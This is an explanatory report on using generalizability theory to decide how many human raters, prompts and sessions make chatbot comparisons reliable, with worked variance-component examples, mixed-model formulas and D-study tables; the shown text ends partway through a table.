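# How many human raters, and which study design, make evaluations of chatbots trustworthy

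## What a chatbot's score measures and what else changes it

Developers and researchers commonly evaluate chatbots by asking people to rate conversations. A rater chats with the chatbot, or reads someone else's conversation with it, and scores a quality such as helpfulness or human-likeness. The evaluators then compare average scores to decide whether one chatbot (a "model" from here on) is better than another.

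Suppose a team reports that its new model scores 4.1 out of 5 and its old one 3.9. A second team checking the result will use different raters and prompts (the messages or tasks that start the conversations), and so will get different conversations. It can expect the same gap only if the 0.2 difference comes from the models rather than from the first team's particular raters, prompts and conversations.

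Any of four things could produce the whole gap between the two models' averages. Raters differ in leniency, and if the new model drew the more generous ones, its average goes up. Prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose either model averages 4.5 on an easy prompt and 3.5 on a hard one. A set with 60% easy prompts then gives an average of 4.1, and a set with 40% gives 3.9. A model may also handle the same prompt well in one conversation, or "session", and poorly in the next. With twenty sessions per model, a single session rated 1 instead of 5 lowers the average by 0.2. Finally, the new model may really be better, but readers can't tell from the reported averages which of the four explanations is right.

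Published studies do report gaps of this size. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) to rate four research chatbots of the time. On a preference question, a model with 2.7 billion parameters averaged 4.19 and a version with 90 million averaged 3.97. Individual ratings had standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.3, and each average typically came from about 68 ratings. With that much variation and that many ratings, the averages of two equally good models would typically differ by 0.14 to 0.22 by chance. Smith and colleagues also found that scores depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because the pool of crowdworkers shifted, so they ran all four models at the same time.

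In generalizability theory, the models are the "object of measurement", which the scores should distinguish, and each other source of variation, such as raters or prompts, is a "facet". The theory began with Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963), who recast reliability as how well one can generalize from one observation to a universe of observations. Shavelson (2009) recounts in *Lee J. Cronbach* that Cronbach had long been dissatisfied with the older theory because it lumped occasions, raters and tasks into a single error term. Generalizability theory instead estimates a separate share of the spread in scores, called a variance component, for each source.

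### Ways of judging a conversation

In a live, or interactive, evaluation, the rater talks to the model and then scores the conversation. In a static evaluation, the rater scores an existing conversation after reading it. The main attraction of static evaluation is that reading takes less time and labor than chatting. It also lets a team compare a new model's conversations with those of earlier systems without collecting the earlier ones again. However, Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, consider static evaluation less reliable than interactive evaluation. Readers may find it harder to judge an exchange they took no part in.

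In the simplest static evaluation, the rater sees one reply to a fixed piece of dialogue, so they cannot tell whether the model repeats or contradicts itself over several turns. *ComperDial* (2024) describes a fuller version in which the model writes each reply from the dialogue so far and the rater then scores the whole dialogue. Some teams skip the human speaker and have the model talk to itself. This is cheap, but nobody steers the conversation or tests how the model responds to a person.

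Raters can score every turn or rate the whole conversation at the end. Scoring by turn catches small differences and shows where in a conversation a model goes wrong. A rating of the whole conversation can capture patterns that no single reply shows, but it depends on memory, and people tend to give extra weight to the beginning and end. Many studies collect both. In *Interpersonal Memory Matters* (2025), for example, six trained students scored each chatbot utterance from 0 to 2 for engagingness and overall quality. After the session, they judged whether the chatbot had achieved its aim.

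The remaining choice is whether raters score one model at a time or choose between two. Individual scores, such as 4.1, are hard to compare across studies because people are worse at placing things on an absolute scale than at telling two things apart, and because the pool of raters changes over time. If the new model scores 4.1 and the old model scored 3.9 in last year's study, the difference reflects both the change of model and the change of raters. Having raters choose between two models avoids the scale and produces a win rate, such as 58%, but it doesn't show whether either model is good.

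Raters can also make pairwise choices either turn by turn or between whole dialogues. In the by-turn version that Smith and colleagues used, the rater sees two replies after each message, one from each model, and the chosen reply becomes part of the conversation, so both models contribute to the transcript. The sensitivity of these methods varies with the models being compared, and this report later covers experiments that examine this.

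### Crossed and nested designs

Whichever method a team uses, it must decide which raters rate which models. In a crossed design, every rater rates every model, while in a nested design, each rater rates only one. The table shows four imaginary raters who see no difference between the two models but differ in leniency.

| Rater | Crossed: new model | Crossed: old model | Nested: new model | Nested: old model |
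|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | – |
| B | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | – |
| C | 4.1 | 4.1 | – | 4.1 |
| D | 3.7 | 3.7 | – | 3.7 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

In the nested design, differences in rater leniency alone reproduce the opening claim exactly. Assigning raters at random would make this less likely as the panels grow, but would not rule it out. In the crossed design, leniency cancels because each rater's generosity raises both models' scores equally. Similarly, giving both models the same prompts ensures that neither gets an easier set.

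Having each rater judge both models does not remove every effect of who the raters are. If rater A enjoys jokes and the new model tells more of them, A will favor the new model, and a panel with fewer people like A would find a smaller gap. Judging one model may also affect how a rater scores the next, which is a reason to vary the order.

Nesting can sometimes make scores slightly more reliable. Brennan (1992), in the teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, describes a hypothetical study in which students' writing ability is measured with three essay prompts. If the same two raters score everything, the generalizability coefficient (the expected reliability of the students' ranking, from 0 to 1) is 0.74. If each prompt has its own pair of raters, the coefficient rises to 0.76, because the tastes of six people average out instead of two. The raters are then nested within prompts, but all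 six still score every student, so no student gains from a lenient pair. Nesting does damage when each of the things being compared has its own raters. Even when raters are nested only within prompts, the study can't distinguish a strict rater from one who disliked that prompt's essays.

Live chats are also nested within raters, because each conversation happens once, with one person. Its score therefore combines that person's strictness, how they steered the conversation, and random variation in the model's replies. When ten people read the same transcript, any differences among their scores must come from the readers.

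### Random and fixed facets

Suppose a cook tries two soup recipes on six relatives, and four prefer the leek. If the cook only wants to know which soup those six relatives would like on Sunday, their votes are enough, and the tasters are a fixed facet. If the cook wants to put the soup on a restaurant menu, the relatives stand in for customers, and the tasters are a random facet. The claim about customers is broader and needs more evidence, because another six people might well have preferred the other recipe.

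In Brennan's essay example with three prompts and two raters, the coefficient is 0.74 when the prompts stand for many others that the investigator could have set. An investigator who cares only about those three prompts may treat them as fixed, which raises the coefficient to 0.88 with the same data. It rises because a student's particular knack for one of the prompts now counts as part of what is being measured instead of as error. But the investigator can then no longer say anything about how the students would do on other prompts.

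*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) reports a similar result with AI systems as the raters. With artificial data on language learners' written requests, the coefficient is 0.93 when three AI raters represent any capable system and 0.98 when the claim covers only those three.

In chatbot evaluations, raters are nearly always a random facet, because the results are usually meant to apply beyond the particular people who took part. Prompts can be fixed or random, depending on the claim. A bank whose chatbot handles only twelve kinds of request could reasonably treat the twelve as fixed. A developer who uses twelve prompts to claim that a general assistant "got better" is treating them as a sample, whether or not the analysis does so. A team cannot treat every facet as fixed. Brennan points out that error would then be zero by definition, because there would be nothing left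 to generalize to.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is the degree to which different raters give the same score to the same item, usually one session. In a comparison of chatbots, reliability is the degree to which the models' average scores would put them in the same order if the study were repeated with new raters and new prompts. Validity is the degree to which the score reflects the quality the evaluators meant to measure. A study can do well on one of these and badly on another.

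Average scores can be reliable even when raters often disagree, if there are enough raters. Suppose that 40% of people would give the new model a 5, 35% a 4, 20% a 3 and 5% a 2, which averages 4.1. For the old model the shares are 35%, 30%, 25% and 10%, which averages 3.9. Two people picked at random would give the new model the same score only about a third of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic that is 0 when raters match no more often than chance and 1 when they always match, would be close to 0. Yet if 1,000 people rate each model independently, and only the people change from one study to the next, the gap between the averages would fall between about 0.12 and 0.28 in 95 out of 100 repeats. With 20 people per model, who disagree just as much, the range would be about −0.4 to 0.8.

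Raters can also agree closely on a score that is a poor guide to general performance. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, analyzes a Californian science test in which pupils carried out five practical tasks and three raters scored each one. Two raters' scores for the same pupils on the same task would correlate at an estimated 0.84 or so. But one rater's score on one task has a reliability of only about 0.32 as a measure of how a pupil does on such tasks in general, because pupils who did well on one task often did poorly on another. Models with uneven strengths across prompts would give the same pattern, and adding more raters per conversation would barely improve reliability.

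Similar strictness among raters does not guarantee reliable scores either. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), AI raters varied less in strictness than human raters, but with two tasks and two raters their reliability coefficient was 0.71, against 0.81 for the humans. Studies that push raters to agree deserve some care for related reasons. The students in *Interpersonal Memory Matters* had to redo a day's batch whenever their agreement fell below 0.6. This rule may reduce carelessness, but it may also teach raters to follow a shared convention, and it adds no new raters or prompts to the average.

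Ratings can be consistent without being valid. If a chatbot confidently invents a medicine dose and every rater, knowing no pharmacology, gives it 5 for accuracy, agreement is perfect, and a second panel of the same kind would repeat the result. Kishore built a less obvious case into the artificial data by making the AI raters, but not the human ones, reward longer answers. The AI scores still correlated at 0.88 with the human average and passed the usual checks. Only a direct test for length revealed the bias. Each additional 9.5 words or so raised the AI score by 0.23 points relative to the human one. Kishore chose the size of that effect, so the exercise shows that the checks can miss a bias, but not how often they do.

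Human raters may also be swayed by the length of replies. Smith and colleagues compared two versions of one chatbot that differed only in a setting that forced replies to be at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Crowdworkers read pairs of conversations and chose which version they would prefer to talk to at length. They picked the one with longer replies 77% of the time. They may have thought it would be better to talk to, or the longer replies may only have looked like more effort. A larger panel would make the 77% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

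## Splitting ratings into their sources of variance

Generalizability theory treats a single rating as a sum. The sum starts from the grand mean, which is the average over all models, prompts and raters, and adds an effect for each thing that could have moved this rating above or below it:

rating = μ + m + p + r + mp + mr + pr + mpr + s + e

Here μ is the grand mean, and m, p and r are the effects of the model, the prompt and the rater. Terms with two or three letters are interactions, which come from a combination rather than from any one of its parts. The session effect, s, is specific to one conversation that a model had on a prompt, and e is the residual. The table shows how the effects could add up to a rating of 5 in an imaginary study with a grand mean of 3.5.

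| Term | What it means for chatbots | Example |
|---|---|---|
| m | The model is better or worse than the others across all prompts and raters | +0.2 |
| p | The prompt draws high or low scores whichever model answers it | +0.4 |
| r | The rater is lenient or strict with everything | +0.3 |
| mp | The model is unusually good or bad at this prompt | −0.1 |
| mr | The rater likes this model more or less than other raters do | +0.2 |
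| pr | The rater is lenient or strict on this prompt, whichever model answers it | 0 |
| mpr | The rater's liking for this model is stronger or weaker on this prompt | +0.1 |
| s | This conversation went better or worse than the model's conversations on this prompt usually do | +0.3 |
| e | Anything else, such as a slip or a passing mood | +0.1 |

A generalizability study, or G study, uses many ratings to estimate how much each of these effects varies, because the effects can't be separated in a single rating. The theory assumes that the effects are uncorrelated, so their variances, called variance components, add up to the total variance of the ratings.

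In a fully crossed design, p, r and pr cancel out of the comparison between models, but s, e and the interactions that involve the model remain.

The mr term, raters differing in which model they prefer, can be larger than the differences between the models. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three fluent Bangla speakers rated eight language models' emoji summaries of 290 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters' averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, but this large r effect didn't bias the comparison between models, because every rater rated every summary. The mr effect, however, made the ranking depend on which raters were included. Claude 3 Haiku ranked first of the eight models without one rater and last without another. The raters disagreed partly because they valued length differently. The models averaged between 2.6 and 5.0 emojis per sentence, and one rater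 gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, while another gave no detectable bonus. Emoji summaries are very different from conversations, but raters who differ in their taste for long replies would produce the same pattern.

Session effects can also be substantial. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and sent each version to each model 100 times. Software scored the answers, so there were no rater effects. For originality, 41% of the variance was between models, 36% between wordings, 12% in the interaction of the two, and the remaining 11% between sessions. For the number of ideas, the session share was 34%. If they had collected only one answer per model and wording, they could not have separated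 the session effect from the interaction.

### A G study by hand

Suppose four raters each score the same three models once, all on one prompt.

| Model | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 3.33 | 4 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3 |

The method follows *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, but replaces students with models and test questions with raters. The first step is to calculate a "mean square" for each source of variance, which measures how far that source's averages spread out.

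The models' averages of 4, 3 and 2 differ from the grand mean by 1, 0 and −1, and the squares of these differences sum to 2. Each average covers four ratings, so the sum of squares for models is 4 × 2 = 8. Dividing this by one less than the number of models gives a mean square of 8 ÷ 2 = 4.

The raters' averages differ from the grand mean by 0.33, 1, −0.67 and −0.67, and the squares of these differences also sum to 2. Each average covers three ratings, so we multiply by 3 to get 6. Dividing by one less than the number of raters gives 6 ÷ 3 = 2.

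The residual is the part of a score that the averages don't predict. Rater 1 scores 0.33 above the grand mean and model A scores 1 above it, so the predicted score for that pair is 4.33. The actual score was 4, so the residual is −0.33. The squares of all twelve residuals add up to 2. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 gives a residual mean square of 0.333.

The mean square for models is not yet the model component, because the averages of equally good models would also differ a little by chance. The three averages have a variance of 1. Each of them averages four ratings, so the residual contributes 0.333 ÷ 4 = 0.083 of that variance, and the rest belongs to the models. In terms of mean squares:

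- models: (4 − 0.333) ÷ 4 = 0.917
- raters: (2 − 0.333) ÷ 3 = 0.556
- residual: 0.333

The components sum to 1.806. About 51% of the variance in single ratings is between models, 31% is leniency, and 18% is residual. In a study with one prompt and one rating per pair, the residual includes the mr effect along with raters' slips and moods. The model component also includes the mp effect, because model A may be good in general or only at this prompt. When a study has only one condition of a facet, such as a single prompt, it can't separate that facet's effects from other components. NCME follows Brennan in calling this "the problem of one".

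A study with several prompts can pull mp out. The arithmetic has more parts but follows the same logic:

model component = (MS for m − MS for mp − MS for mr + MS for mpr) ÷ (prompts × raters)

MS stands for mean square. The formula adds the last one back because subtracting the two interaction mean squares removes it twice. In an exercise by Brennan, 100 students answer five essay questions and six raters score every answer. The mean squares are 6.20 for students, 1.60 for students by questions, 0.26 for students by raters and 0.16 for the three-way term. The student component is therefore (6.20 − 1.60 − 0.26 + 0.16) ÷ 30 = 0.15. The component for students by questions is larger, at (1.60 − 0.16) ÷ 6 = 0.24. In a chatbot study with these numbers, the ranking of models would depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

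### Why live chat mixes the session with the rater

What the components in the hand-worked example mean also depends on how the raters encountered the models. Suppose they all read the same transcript from each model. If model A's transcript happened to be a good one, all four of its scores go up, and this session effect becomes part of the 0.917 component for models.

Now suppose that each rater chatted with each model instead. Each of the twelve conversations then affects only one score, so the session effect moves into the residual of 0.333, which already contains mr. Rater 4 gave model A 0.67 points more than the averages predict. Rater 4 may like A more than other people do, or that chat may have gone unusually well. We can't tell which from the scores, because rater 4 had only one chat with A. Recruiting a thousand raters on the same plan would not separate the two effects, only give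 a very precise estimate of their sum.

One way to separate them is to have raters repeat a chat with the same model and prompt. Any difference between a rater's two scores comes from the session or from inconsistent rating, and the part that stays the same is that rater's lasting reaction to the model. If the variance between repeated chats in the example were 0.25, only about 0.083 of the residual would be left for mr. The two chats are not fully independent, though, because the rater remembers the first and may steer the second differently.

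The alternative is to give the transcripts to other raters. If several readers agree that one of A's conversations was better than another, the difference lies in the conversations and not in one reader's taste. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had 117 crowdworkers rate 200 transcripts in which one person recommended films to another, with about five raters per transcript. Differences between the conversations accounted for 30% of the variance in single ratings of satisfaction, but only 12% for humanness. The rest came from differences in the raters' strictness and from residual variance. Both speakers were human, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a chatbot's conversations vary. They do show that the conversation can account for a small share of the variance in single ratings,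 and that this share depends on the question.

Outside readers' ratings may not reflect how a session felt to the person chatting. *Online vs Offline* (2024), which compared the two kinds of rating for social chatbots, concluded that outside ratings did not mirror users' own. A team that cares about users' experience therefore has more reason to pay for repeated chats. Rating transcripts suits a team that wants to know whether a conversation was good by a standard others can apply.

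### Estimating the components from real data

The mean-squares calculation requires a complete table, in which every rater has scored every model the same number of times. *GeneralizIT*, a Python package by Smith, Kline and Kline (2024) that automates the calculation, accepts only data without gaps. Chatbot studies rarely produce such data, because raters drop out, conversations crash and some people rate more than others.

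Most analysts therefore estimate the components with a mixed-effects statistical model. This is an equation like the one above, in which each effect comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Software searches for the variances that best account for the ratings that exist, so it doesn't need the missing ones. In lme4, a widely used package for the programming language R, the full chatbot equation looks like this:

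```
rating ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|prompt) + (1|rater)
       + (1|model:prompt) + (1|model:rater) + (1|prompt:rater)
       + (1|model:prompt:rater) + (1|model:prompt:session)
```

The term `(1|rater)` gives each rater their own shift up or down, and a colon marks a combination. The residual needs no term of its own because the software reports it automatically. A study can include only the terms that its design can separate. For example, if each rater sees only one session per model and prompt, the three-way term can't be separated from the residual.

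Kishore's tutorial of November 2026 runs a G study of this kind on simulated ratings of learners' requests. Three AI raters score each of 120 requests five times under each of four versions of the scoring instructions. On the complete data, lme4 and the mean-square method give the same variance components to three decimal places. Deleting 3% of the ratings at random changes no component by more than 0.001.

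That result applies to ratings that are missing at random. If raters abandon conversations with the worse chatbot when it frustrates them, the missing ratings are mostly low, and the remaining ones make that chatbot look better than it is. The statistical model can correct for this only to the extent that the observed ratings predict which ones are missing.

Estimated components can be negative, although a true variance can't. This happens when the averages for a source differ by less than we'd expect from chance alone. In Sadab and Sakhawat's study, for example, the mean squares were 11.85 for models, 20.25 for models by raters and 0.64 for the three-way term. They don't report the mean square for models by sentences, but even if it were zero, the formula above would give (11.85 − 20.25 + 0.64) ÷ 870, or about −0.009. Yet they use a positive model component to project how reliable larger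 panels would be, so those projections are probably too optimistic.

The usual remedy is to set a negative estimate to zero, but analysts differ on when to do so. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) keeps negative values while solving for the remaining components and replaces them with zero only in the results, because setting a component to zero too early changes the others calculated from it. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, sets them to zero before computing the reliability coefficients. Software such as lme4 reports zero instead of a negative variance. A zero from any of these methods means that the study could not distinguish the effect from noise, though a larger study might well find an effect.

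Any component estimated from only three or four models or raters is very imprecise. With three models, the standard error of their mean square is as large as the mean square itself. With 30, it would be about a quarter of the mean square. In the hand-worked example, if the effects are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the model component of 0.917 runs from about 0.2 to 39, even if we treat the residual as known. Scores between 1 and 5 can't have a variance above 4, so the data give no useful upper limit on the component.

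Kishore's intervals show the same contrast within a single study. The variance component for the 120 learner requests was 1.089, with an interval from 0.845 to 1.456. The component for the AI raters' severity was 0.077, and its interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136 because there were only three raters. Having the same three raters score each request more often would hardly narrow that interval. Kishore suggests writing six to ten versions of the scoring instructions, since new wordings are easy to produce, and, when no other AI raters are available, limiting the claim to the ones used.

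Teams that compare two or three named chatbots can avoid part of this problem. They don't need to know how much models vary in general, so they can treat the models as fixed and estimate the gap between them directly. They still need to estimate the mr and mp components, which determine how much the gap would change with new raters and prompts. A study with two models and 200 raters contains 200 separate preferences between the two, which is enough to estimate mr fairly well for that pair. Two raters would provide almost no information about how people's preferences differ, even if they rated 200 models.

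### Treating prompts as fixed while claiming a general result

A team can estimate every variance component correctly and still leave important ones out of its significance test. The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), which applies the idea to language models, explains it with a thought experiment Clark used. One researcher picks nouns and verbs at random, tests people on them and finds a significantly higher score for the nouns. Another picks different nouns and verbs and finds a significantly higher score for the verbs. Both may be right about the words they used, but neither has good evidence about nouns and verbs in general, because their tests accounted for chance in the choice of people but not of words.

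The equivalent in chatbot evaluation is to test two models on a few prompts, count every rating as independent evidence and conclude that one model is better. Suppose two models are equally good on average over all the prompts users might send, but the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across prompts. A team draws ten prompts and collects 200 ratings for each model on each prompt. If ratings on the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the team will calculate a standard error of about 0.03 for the average gap. But the random choice of ten prompts alone gives that average a standard deviation of about 0.16. Using an ordinary test at the 5% level, the team would wrongly declare one model better about 70% of the time. Collecting more ratings on the same ten prompts would make this worse, because it would shrink the calculated standard error without reducing the error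 from the choice of prompts.

A sounder test computes the gap between the models on each prompt and compares the average gap with the spread of the ten gaps. This brings the false alarm rate back to about 5%. A mixed-effects statistical model with an mp term does much the same and can also account for variation among raters.

Analysts can make the same mistake with raters. The usual analysis of Sadab and Sakhawat's data averages the three raters' scores and treats the 290 sentences as the evidence. It found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three raters as a sample of possible raters, none of the 28 was significant. The first analysis divides the mean square for models by the residual mean square and gets a ratio of about 19, where equal models would give about 1. The second divides it by the mean square for the model-by-rater interaction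 and gets 0.59. With three raters, the second test would have missed most real differences, so it is poor evidence that the models are equally good. But the 19 significant pairs are evidence only about what those three people prefer.

Disagreement between raters is especially easy to miss when the raters are AIs, because a team can cheaply repeat one rater's ratings. In Kishore's simulated data, repeated runs of one AI rater with one set of instructions agreed almost perfectly, with Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement statistic on which 1 is perfect) between 0.91 and 0.94. Run-to-run variation was only 6.7% of the total variance, but disagreement among the AI raters about which requests were better made up another 9.5%, which repeated runs of a single rater can't detect.

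In *The Generalizability Crisis*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni later extended Clark's argument from words to tasks, research sites and other features that researchers hold fixed while making general claims. In an analysis of automatic benchmarks, the US standards agency NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. It notes that evaluators often report an average score without saying which they mean, and recommends that they state it. The uncertainty differs between the two even when the averages are identical.

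Prompts are hardly ever a random sample. Developers write them, or pick them from logs because they look interesting, and no formula can make a convenient set representative. An analysis that treats prompts as random therefore generalizes only to prompts that the same procedure might have produced. Brennan leaves it to the investigator to define which prompts and raters are acceptable, and warns other readers to check whether that definition suits their own purposes. The selection also affects the variance components. If ten prompts are light rewordings of one another, the estimates for p and mp will be too small for a claim about varied requests. An imperfect estimate of the variation between prompts is still easier to defend than ignoring that variation, which amounts to assuming it is zero.

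### The objection that ratings are ordinal

All the calculations so far treat the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. But ratings give only an order, so a 5 is better than a 4 by an unknown amount. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) argues for ordinal methods in research on human–computer interaction and describes the dispute over averaging such scores as nearly a century old.

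The objection matters in practice because unequal steps can reverse a comparison. Suppose model A always scores 3, while model B scores 5 in 40% of conversations and 2 in the rest. B has the higher average, at 3.2. But if 2 means "wrong" and 3 means "correct but dull", users may care far more about this step than any other. If the scores from 1 to 5 are worth 0, 1, 4, 5 and 6 to them, A's average value is 4 and B's is 3. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) proves that such reversals are possible. It also cites a 2019 review in which 31 of 38 papers treated the steps as equal and only one justified doing so.

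Unequal or missing steps in the rating scale can also distort variance components. For example, two raters may both find the new model slightly better. The lenient rater gives both models 5, the top of the scale, but would score the new one higher if possible. The strict rater gives the new model 4 and the old one 3. Their scores therefore show different gaps between the models, and the analysis counts this difference as mr even though the scale's upper limit caused it. Kishore advises checking the results with an ordinal method when the scale is short or many scores are at either end.

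In an ordinal mixed-effects statistical model, the terms for models, prompts and raters instead add up to a position on a hidden, continuous scale of quality. Cut points divide that scale into the categories a rater can choose. The software estimates the cut points from the data, so they can be unevenly spaced. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), a study of AI-written statements meant to win agreement among people with different views, used such an analysis and let each model's effect vary by participant and by question. These varying effects are the mr and mp terms in another form.

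Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, tested how much the choice between ordinal and linear analysis matters. They fitted ordinal models to ratings from earlier evaluations of generated text and used the results to simulate experiments that compared two systems, with 3 or 10 raters per item and 50, 100 or 500 items. The ordinal analysis detected true differences more often than the linear one in every setting, and its advantage was largest when ratings varied a lot and the difference was small. With 50 items, it did about as well as the linear analysis with 100. The simulation somewhat favored the ordinal analysis because the data came from an ordinal model. Real ratings may not fit such a model as well, so the saving in items could be smaller.

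Many-facet Rasch measurement is an older answer to the same objection, and it also corrects scores for the strictness of whoever gave them. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, set out its equation for the choice between two neighboring scores, such as 3 and 4:

log odds of the higher score = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

Quality describes what is being judged, such as a session, and severity describes the rater. Difficulty describes the question, since raters may give high marks more readily for fluency than for insight. The threshold applies to the step between the two scores. If a session has a quality of 1, the question has a difficulty of 0 and the threshold is 0.5, a rater of average severity (0) has log odds of 0.5 of choosing 4 over 3, which is a probability of 62%. For a strict rater with a severity of 1, the log odds are −0.5 and the probability is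 38%. By estimating severity, the method can place both raters' scores on one scale. As *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, this prevents one model from outranking another just because its judge was more lenient.

The correction doesn't work when each model has its own raters, because low ratings could come from either a strict group or a bad model. Raters don't need to share every session, though, because those who share some sessions with others can link the whole panel.

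Rasch analysis can also reveal faults in the rating scale. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. On some questions the estimated thresholds were out of order, which suggests that the answer categories did not work as successive steps. One of these questions, on violence, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, so checking agreement alone would have missed the problem. The usual fix is to merge neighboring categories.

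The basic Rasch equation has no mr term, so it allows for a rater who is harsh on every chatbot but not for one who is harsh only on the new model. The second kind of harshness matters more when comparing chatbots. Analysts can add interaction terms, as Sachdeva and Boudol did to find questions on which particular raters were unusually severe. The basic equation also assumes that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes this assumption as potentially unrealistic, and newer versions of the equation relax it.

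Researchers in language testing have long used the two approaches together. Rasch measurement identifies the individual raters or questions that need attention and adjusts the scores to account for them. Variance components can be used to project how reliable a different panel would be, which Rasch measurement does not do directly. Kishore therefore recommends variance components for planning a study and Rasch measurement for diagnosing problems with its raters.

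## Calculating how many raters, prompts and sessions a comparison needs

A decision study, or D study, uses the variance components from a G study to predict how precise other designs would be. A team that has compared two models with five raters can calculate how precise the comparison would have been with ten raters, or with twice as many prompts, without collecting more ratings.

The calculations below use one set of invented components, for ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

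| Component | Source of the variation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| m | True differences between models | 0.04 |
| p | Prompt difficulty | 0.10 |
| r | Rater leniency | 0.20 |
| mp | Models doing better on some prompts than others | 0.08 |
| mr | Raters preferring different models | 0.03 |
| pr | Raters being lenient on some prompts | 0.10 |
| s | Sessions going well or badly | 0.10 |
| e | Residual, including mpr | 0.45 |

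The components sum to 1.10, so true differences between models make up less than 4% of the variance in single ratings. A share this small is realistic, at least when the raters are AIs. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had nine AI judges score 42 chatbot set-ups. Differences between the set-ups made up 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance on two widely used sets of prompts, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.

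### Relative and absolute error

Suppose several models each give one reply to 120 prompts, and five raters score every reply. Each model then has 600 ratings. Absolute error is the difference between a model's average in this study and the average it would get from unlimited raters, prompts and sessions. Every component except m contributes to it, and averaging shrinks each contribution:

absolute error variance = (σ²p + σ²mp + σ²s) / prompts + (σ²r + σ²mr) / raters + (σ²pr + σ²e) / ratings

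Here σ² marks a variance component, and "ratings" means the number of ratings per model.

Relative error is the error in a model's position compared with the other models in the study. A strict panel lowers every model's average equally, which leaves their positions unchanged. The same is true of hard prompts, so three components drop out:

relative error variance = (σ²mp + σ²s) / prompts + σ²mr / raters + σ²e / ratings

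With five raters and 120 prompts, the relative error variance is 0.0015 + 0.006 + 0.00075 = 0.00825. The absolute error variance is about six times as large, at 0.049. Most of it comes from leniency, which contributes 0.20 ÷ 5 = 0.04.

Each kind of error has its own coefficient:

generalizability coefficient = σ²m / (σ²m + relative error variance)

dependability coefficient = σ²m / (σ²m + absolute error variance)

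For this design, the generalizability coefficient is 0.83 and the dependability coefficient is 0.45. The study would rank the models fairly reliably, but their scores would depend heavily on who the five raters were. Kishore recommends the generalizability coefficient for rankings and correlations. The dependability coefficient suits claims about the level of a score, such as whether a chatbot meets a required average of 4 before launch, and comparisons between studies that used different prompts.

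### The error in a difference between two models

A team that wants to know whether its new model beats the old one cares about the gap between two averages. Suppose one rater scores models A and B on the same prompt. Subtracting one rating from the other gives:

A's rating − B's rating = (mA − mB) + (mpA − mpB) + (mrA − mrB) + (sA − sB) + (eA − eB)

The grand mean, p, r and pr have disappeared because they are the same in both ratings.

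The first bracket is the true gap, and the other four are error. Each is a difference between two independent effects, so its variance is twice the component. The study then averages these errors, but over different numbers of things. The mp and session effects take a new value only when the prompt changes. If five people read the same poor reply, all five scores suffer, and averaging them doesn't help. The mr effect takes a new value for each rater, and the residual for each rating. Therefore:

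variance of the gap = 2 × [(σ²mp + σ²s) / prompts + σ²mr / raters + σ²e / ratings]

This is twice the relative error variance. For five raters and 120 prompts it is 0.0165, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.128.

The smallest detectable difference is the true gap that would give a significant result 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.36 here. An observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of observed gaps to exceed that threshold. A team that collected 1,200 ratings in this way would probably miss a true gap of 0.2, the difference between 4.1 and 3.9.

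Suppose five people rated the old model last year on 120 prompts, and five others rate the new one this year on another 120. The effects of raters and prompts then don't cancel, so the variance of the difference between the models' scores is twice the absolute error variance, and the smallest detectable difference rises to 0.88.

### Six hundred ratings arranged in different ways

The next table keeps the number of ratings at 600 per model and changes only who rates what. Both models always get the same prompts, with one session for each.

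| Raters | Prompts | Arrangement | Smallest detectable difference | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | Everyone judges both models on every prompt | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 60 | Everyone judges both models on every prompt | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 20 | Everyone judges both models on every prompt | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| 60 | 600 | Each rater judges both models on ten prompts of their own | 0.16 | 0.96 |
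| 120 | 600 | As above, but each rater judges only one model | 0.28 | 0.89 |

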